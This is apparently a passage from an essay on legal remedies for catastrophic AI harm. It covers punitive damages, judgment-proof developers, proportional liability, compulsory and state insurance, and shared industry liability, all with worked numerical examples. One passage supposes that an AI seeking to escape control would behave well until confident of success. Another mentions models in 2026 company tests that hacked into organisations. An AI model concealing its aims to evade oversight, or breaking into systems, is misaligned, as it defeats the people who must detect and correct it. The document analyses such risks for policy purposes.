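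English courts award "exemplary" damages, but since *Rookes v. Barnard* (1964) they have mostly limited them to oppressive acts by officials and to defendants who expected to make more from the wrong than they would owe the victim. A developer that knowingly left out a safeguard because paying claims would cost less might fall into the second group, but one that took every known precaution would not. Italy's highest court ruled in 2017 that Italian courts can enforce foreign punitive awards if the foreign law makes them predictable and sets limits. An award set by a fixed formula in an American statute would have a better chance there than a jury's unrestricted award. A European government that wanted to charge for risk could avoid these limits on punitive damages by using a levy.

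### Suppressed incidents and disasters without warning

Under Weil's method, a court can charge a developer for the disaster risk only if someone suffers an ordinary injury and wins a lawsuit over it. A developer could therefore try to eliminate the small incidents without making the disaster less likely. Suppose that filters costing $100 million a year would prevent all 100 ordinary injuries in the running example but leave the disaster risk unchanged. Society would gain nothing, because the filters cost as much as the harm they prevent. But the developer's annual costs, including the filters, would fall from $600 million to $150 million, because it would no longer face any claims through which a court could charge it for the disaster risk.

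Weil says this worries him, though he sees no strong reason to expect it. His formula gives some protection, because it sets larger awards for injuries closely related to the disaster and keeps the total the same when there are fewer claims. If only five victims a year recovered instead of 25, each would collect $90 million for the disaster instead of $18 million. But that is a ratio of at least 90 to 1, so the awards would exceed the constitutional limits by the most when few victims recover, which is when the formula relies on large awards. Larger awards also give the developer more reason to hide its part in an injury, since avoiding one successful claim would save it $22 million or more instead of $1 million.

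Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that the method is limited because some disasters may give no warning. For example, a capable AI system that wanted to escape control might behave well until it was confident of succeeding.

Weil replies that a few incidents would be enough, and that in principle none has to happen, because a developer that expects to pay for near misses has a reason to prevent them. He also thinks many dangerous systems would reveal themselves early, because they have narrow goals, misjudge their chances or try to take control and fail. Even if one system gave no warning, a slightly different one might, so a developer could not count on avoiding every claim.

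The hacking incidents in AI companies' tests in 2026 support part of this reply, because the models behaved dangerously but did limited damage. But many of the organisations they broke into would struggle to win even ordinary damages, for the reasons given earlier. A near miss with no victim is a bigger problem for the proposal. If police arrest a terrorist who used a model to design a pathogen but had not yet released it, nobody is injured, and *TransUnion* would bar everyone who had been at risk from claiming damages in federal court.

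The number of warnings also limits how large a disaster the method can cover. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, estimates that with 1,000 warnings for each catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten, they probably could not deter the most extreme risks. In the running example, suppose the ordinary injuries stopped and one related accident happened every ten years. To collect $450 million a year, the court would have to charge about $4.5 billion per accident, which the developer could pay. If such an accident happened only once in 200 years, the charge would be $90 billion, more than the $50 billion the developer has. For disasters that give so little warning, Weil would consider requiring government approval before a model's release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for new medicines.

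## What happens when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay

A $90 billion award deters a developer with $50 billion no more than a $50 billion award would. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, makes the point with smaller sums: someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000. If w is what a firm can pay, its costs under strict liability are no longer x + p(x)h but

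x + p(x) × min(h, w)

where min(h, w) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's money. In the running example, h is $500 billion but w is only $50 billion, so the developer ignores nine-tenths of the disaster.

A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care. It may also take up activities it should avoid, as when a utility with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. It also has little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for a $500 billion policy would be $500 million a year, and $450 million of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

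### Two disasters that cost the developer the same

Ramakrishnan considers a developer that has less than $1 trillion and can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The next table adds assumed figures, in which the developer has $800 billion and a jury is more likely to find it careless if it chooses the more dangerous release.

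| | 1% chance of $1 trillion | 1% chance of $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before damages | $20 billion | $22 billion |
| Expected harm | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected payment under strict liability | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Profit after that payment | $12 billion | $14 billion |
| Chance that a jury finds it careless | 50% | 90% |
| Expected payment under negligence | $4 billion | $7.2 billion |
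| Profit after that payment | $16 billion | $14.8 billion |

Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer everything it has, so it chooses the more profitable release, even though that release's expected harm far exceeds what it earns. Under negligence, the safer release gives the developer a better chance of owing nothing. That improvement is worth $3.2 billion here, more than the $2 billion of extra profit from the other release.

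But the advantage of negligence is limited. If the dangerous release earned an extra $4 billion, the developer would choose it under either rule. Even if juries always excused the safer release and condemned the dangerous one, the difference would be worth only $8 billion to the developer, while the dangerous release would add $40 billion of expected harm.

Ramakrishnan's second example shows the same limit, with a developer that has only $5 billion. It uses the basic, advanced and comprehensive safety programmes from the earlier discussion of the Hand formula, which cost $10 million, $50 million and $200 million and leave a 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. Under strict liability, the developer buys the basic programme, because its total expected cost is $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced one. If a negligence court required the advanced programme,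 the developer would buy it for $50 million and owe nothing. But if the court required the comprehensive programme, the developer would still buy the basic one and risk bankruptcy, because its expected cost would be $60 million instead of $200 million.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes. But by the arithmetic, a firm that cares only about money has reason to adopt only the advanced one. Shavell proves more generally that a firm with few enough assets ignores the standard of care.

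Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability may give a company's engineers and sales staff more say over decisions about risk. Its lawyers would lose an argument they can make to executives under negligence, that following best practice might save the company from ruin.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows, however, that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when precautions cost money instead of effort. One reason is that money already spent on safety can't be taken as damages if a disaster bankrupts the firm, which makes safety slightly cheaper for it. But if the disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, the discount is only a tenth of a cent per dollar.

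### Paying only for the harm that carelessness caused

Negligence has its own weakness, since courts can set the standard of care too high or too low. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014), in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability*, look for a rule that copes with both bankruptcy and mistaken standards. They favour making a careless defendant pay the harm multiplied by the probability that its carelessness caused it:

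share of the harm owed = (p − p*) ÷ p

Here p is the chance of an accident given the care the defendant took, and p* is the chance if the defendant had met the standard of care. Suppose carelessness raises the chance from 40% (p*) to 50% (p). One in five accidents is then due to carelessness, so the defendant pays 20% of the harm. It would pay nothing under the ordinary standard of proof and the full amount under a relaxed one.

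The running example shows why the smaller payment can work better, assuming that every victim sues and that the testing and monitoring programmes reduce the chance of the disaster but not its size.

| | Strict liability | Negligence, full damages | Negligence, proportional damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer has $50 billion, court requires testing | Buys neither | Buys testing | Buys testing |
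| Developer has $200 billion, court wrongly requires monitoring too | Buys testing | Buys both | Buys testing |

Testing alone is best for society, and only proportional damages lead the developer to choose it in both cases. In the first case, a developer that released an untested model would pay a third of the ordinary harm, or $33 million a year. It would also lose its whole $50 billion in the disaster, because even a third of $500 billion is more than it has. Together these losses average about $83 million a year, so the developer spends $60 million on testing. In the second case, full damages push the developer to buy the wasteful monitoring programme to escape liability. Proportional damages charge it only for the harm that monitoring would have prevented, which is less than monitoring costs.

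Stremitzer and Tabbach prove that proportional damages never do worse than full damages in their model. Proportional damages also do at least as well as strict liability unless the court sets the standard of care too low, in which case either rule may be better. Stremitzer and Tabbach think courts more often set it too high, because after an accident it is easy to believe that someone must have been careless.

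They would have courts refuse evidence about which victims the carelessness harmed, even if the evidence cost nothing, because it leads back to all-or-nothing awards. This is hard to accept. In the earlier chatbot case, it would rule out replaying conversations to find the four people whom a safeguard would have saved, and their families would receive only part of their losses even though they could prove all of them.

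To apply the rule, courts also need figures for p and p*, which they can often get for medical treatment but not for an AI disaster. A developer that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm that remains, so proportional damages improve care without producing a liability rate near 1.

Their method for setting minimum capital or insurance is more directly useful. Under a negligence rule, a firm needs enough at stake to outweigh what it would save by being careless. Skipping the testing programme saves $60 million a year. If the 1-in-1,000 disaster were the only harm, the developer would need $60 million divided by 1/1,000, or $60 billion, at stake to prefer testing. Under strict liability it would need $180 billion, because testing would remove only a third of its expected liability. Both sums are well below the $500 billion the disaster would cost.

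### What victims could collect from a real developer

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It also faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm.

In December an auction drew a bid of just over $32 million for Character.ai's platform, brand and AI models, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million for a licence and some other assets. Both sales still needed a judge's approval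 at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, the app will continue under a new owner that doesn't have to pay the old owner's victims. Those victims will have to seek payment from the sale proceeds along with the company's other creditors, and in an American bankruptcy injured people normally rank behind lenders with a claim on particular assets. If victims were owed $50 million and ranked equally with $50 million of other debts, sale proceeds of $52 million would pay them about half of what they were owed, before lawyers' fees.

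Suppose investors value one of the largest developers at $1.75 trillion. That is three and a half times the cost of the disaster in the running example, but victims couldn't collect most of it.

A developer worth $1 trillion today could be the developer in the running example, able to pay only $50 billion after the disaster. A company's market value is its share price multiplied by the number of shares, and the price depends on the profits that investors expect. Few would expect large profits from a company whose model had just destroyed a power grid. Customers would leave, the government might shut the model down, and the company could raise little by selling new shares while it owed $500 billion. Victims could claim its cash, its computers and whatever the business was still worth, but ordinarily not the shareholders' other wealth, because the law limits shareholders' loss to what they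 paid for their shares.

Market value still matters for deterrence. If the disaster would wipe out $1 trillion of share value, a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of it gives shareholders an expected loss of $1 billion a year, which is more than the expected harm. A board that considered this would be more careful than a liability rate of 12.5% suggests. But shareholders would lose the same $1 trillion whether the disaster cost $500 billion or $5 trillion, so that loss gives them no extra reason to prefer the smaller disaster. The prospect of enormous profits from winning a race against competitors may also outweigh the fear of losing everything.

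### Compulsory insurance

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, and to carry more of it as their models become more capable. Suppose a law makes the developer in the running example buy $150 billion of cover on top of its own $50 billion. Victims could then collect $200 billion after the disaster. The expected payment for the disaster would rise from $50 million to $200 million a year, and the effective liability rate from 12.5% to 37.5%.

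A fair premium for that policy is $150 million a year, and the developer pays it whether or not the disaster happens. A premium that reflects the developer's own risk is therefore an ex ante charge, but it covers only the insured part of the harm.

Whether the developer becomes more careful depends on which precautions the insurer can observe. If the premium falls by a third when the developer buys the testing programme, testing saves $50 million on the premium and $25 million on the developer's own payments. The $75 million total exceeds the programme's $60 million cost, so the developer tests. If the insurer can't tell whether the developer tests, the premium stays the same and testing saves only $25 million, so the developer doesn't test, even though the liability rate is still 37.5%.

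Compulsory insurance can lead a firm to take less care. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy. Because the policy protects its own money, the utility might cut back on inspections and staff training that the insurer can't check. The premium would still discourage it from building a plant that wasn't worth the risk.

A law could instead require every developer to hold enough assets of its own to cover the harm it might cause. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that such rules may shut out firms that ought to be in business. A $500 billion requirement would exclude the developer in the running example even if it could easily pay $500 million a year for the risk.

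A more basic difficulty is finding an insurer. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses a version of the industry's traditional criteria: losses should happen by chance, insurers should be able to estimate them and cap the largest, and the premium has to suit both sides. An AI disaster fails at least the criteria on estimation and size. The paper also distinguishes policies that expressly cover AI losses, policies that exclude them, and older policies that don't mention AI, which may leave an insurer paying for harm its premiums didn't account for. An insurer that discovers such an exposure may well exclude AI losses, which would reduce the amount the developer can pay.

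### When insurers make their customers safer

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout asks when insurance reduces harm overall, even though it leaves insured firms with less to lose. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and therefore has an interest in the answer, though he says the company did not fund the research.

Insurers can charge careful customers less, make customers pay the first part of any loss, inspect them, and refuse claims from those who broke the policy's terms. But insurers have also set premiums too low to win business, accepted box-ticking in place of real precautions, and encouraged customers to hide information that might help a claimant. Trout finds that insurers have the most room to improve safety where other pressures are weak. A maker already loses sales if its product hurts the people who buy it. It faces less of this pressure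 to prevent a catastrophe that would mainly hurt other people, and company founders tend to underestimate such catastrophes.

He therefore recommends requiring only the few largest developers to buy insurance, and only for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover them all. With no competitors, it couldn't lose customers to a rival that asked fewer questions, and it would benefit from its own safety research. A broad requirement to buy small policies from any insurer would do much less good.

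Trout would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. If the developer bought its $150 billion policy from its own captive and put no new money into the captive, victims could still collect only $50 billion.

A specialised insurer probably won't emerge unless the law requires developers to buy insurance, because no developer gains by being the first to pay for losses that would otherwise fall on third parties.

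### The nuclear model

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a structure for AI catastrophes similar to the one American nuclear plants have under the Price-Anderson Act. According to the paper, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry together covers about another $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes adapting the nuclear rules to events in which frontier AI causes a catastrophe or easily could have. Only developers would be liable. Their liability would be strict but capped, and they would have to insure up to the cap. Making one party liable keeps down legal costs and lets the insurer know how much it could owe. But a hospital or power company that used a model recklessly would owe the victims nothing, so it would have one less reason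 to be careful.

A legal cap would not necessarily reduce what developers pay, because bankruptcy already limits it. Trout would set the cap well above that limit. The effect depends on the amount. If Congress copied the nuclear limits, the money available for the disaster in the running example would fall from $50 billion to about $13.5 billion, and the effective liability rate would fall from 12.5% to about 6%. The government would compensate victims for the rest, but that money would not deter the developer. A $200 billion cap would raise the rate to 37.5%.

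Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make AI developers more careful, and thinks it would mostly lead them to build less. But the decision to release a model may create most of the danger, which weakens this objection.

Nuclear insurers have influenced plant safety. They send engineers to inspect plants, and they estimate risk by studying how an accident could unfold, because accidents are too rare to estimate it from their frequency. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which carries out its own inspections. In one case, after a utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the government regulator, and the utility's chief executive lost his job. An AI insurer would have a harder task, because a reactor keeps roughly the same design for decades while a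 developer may replace its model within months.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer can't pay the full cost of a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. State funds already work this way for insurance companies: when one fails, the others contribute. Each developer's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

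If the developer in the running example had four rivals that could each pay $50 billion, victims could collect $250 billion, and the rate across the industry would rise to about 46%. But the developer would still lose only $50 billion, so testing would still save it only $25 million a year.

Its rivals would now care whether it tested, because cutting the chance of its disaster by a third would save each of them about $17 million a year, or $67 million in total. Adding the developer's own saving of $25 million brings the total above the cost of the programme, so all five would gain from an agreement to pay for it. Friedman expects developers to reach such agreements, share safety tools and perhaps form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. He suggests an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate without fear of being sued.

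A developer could become more reckless if its rivals share the cost of the harm it causes, so under Friedman's simplest design it must spend everything it has before they pay. He worries that this might destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, or let a less careful competitor buy its technology. A law could instead require rivals to contribute before the developer has spent everything, and treat their money as a loan.

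The formula for the shares is weak because it relies on computing power and revenue, which are easy to measure but don't fall when a developer buys a testing programme. The rivals may also be poorer than expected when they have to pay, because one company's disaster could destroy investors' confidence in all of them. And the scheme doesn't help victims who can't win against the first developer.

### The state as insurer of last resort

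No group of companies could pay for the worst disasters. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure against them and charge developers a compulsory fee for each large training run. He objects to relying on punitive damages, partly because a developer might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to make its models safer.

A government agency would estimate how much various disasters would cost, and experts, including those at the developers, would estimate how likely they were. Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage honest answers. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and the agency pays most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If the group expected 10% of experts to choose a probability of 1 in 100 and 30% do, those experts earn a bonus. People who hold a view usually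 expect it to be more common than people who don't hold it do, so an expert can expect the highest payment from answering honestly, as long as most others are honest too.

A developer would have a strong reason to lie about its own risk, since a low estimate would reduce its fee. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee and making sure that independent experts greatly outnumber developers. A developer might then exaggerate its rivals' risks. The method also can't correct a mistake that most experts share, so the difficulty of estimating rare disasters would still affect the fee.

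If the estimates were right, the fee could cover the $450 million of expected disaster harm that the developer doesn't already pay for. The developer's total payments would then reach $525 million a year, and the effective liability rate would be 87.5%. The payments would exclude only the ordinary injuries that go uncompensated.

Trout also describes the fee as a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others. He points out that a government couldn't compensate anyone after human extinction either. The fee can still deter, because the developer pays it before any such catastrophe. It therefore doesn't need an insurance scheme, and the government could spend the money on something else.

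Trout would spend some of it on safety research, with a formula that favours projects several developers support. If one developer gave a project $4 million, the project would get $4 million. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would raise the total to $16 million.

The fee has to depend on what a developer does. Trout criticises the government's fees for nuclear plants because they were based on each plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reward for running the plants safely. His own suggestion to base the fee on computing power could have the same fault unless the experts also assessed each developer's safeguards.

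### Which remedies need legislation

The next table compares these measures, assuming that premiums and fees fall by a third when the developer buys the $60 million testing programme.

| Measure | Effective liability rate | What testing saves the developer each year |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 12.5% | $25 million |
| Nuclear limits of about $13.5 billion | about 6% | about $13 million |
| Compulsory insurance up to $200 billion | 37.5% | $75 million |
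| Shared liability among five developers | about 46% across the industry | $25 million, plus $67 million for its rivals |
| State insurance with a full risk-based fee | 87.5% | $175 million |

Every measure below the first row would need a statute. A court can order a developer to compensate the people it has injured, but it can't require every developer to buy insurance, cap all developers' liability, or charge a company for a disaster that a competitor caused. Nor can it impose a levy, because a levy is a tax.

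Private parties could do some of this without a legislature. Developers could form a mutual insurer, and a hospital could refuse to buy a model from a developer that lacks enough insurance. But the hospital would mainly want protection for its own losses and its patients', so other people would benefit only incidentally.

Victims can sometimes collect more if a court holds another defendant liable too. Shavell notes that making a parent company or business partner liable helps if it has money of its own and some control over the risk. Megan Garcia made this kind of claim against Google. If a partner with $150 billion shared liability for the disaster in the running example, victims could collect $200 billion and the rate would reach 37.5% without a new law. But each victim would first have to prove that the partner was legally responsible, and few companies could pay $150 billion.
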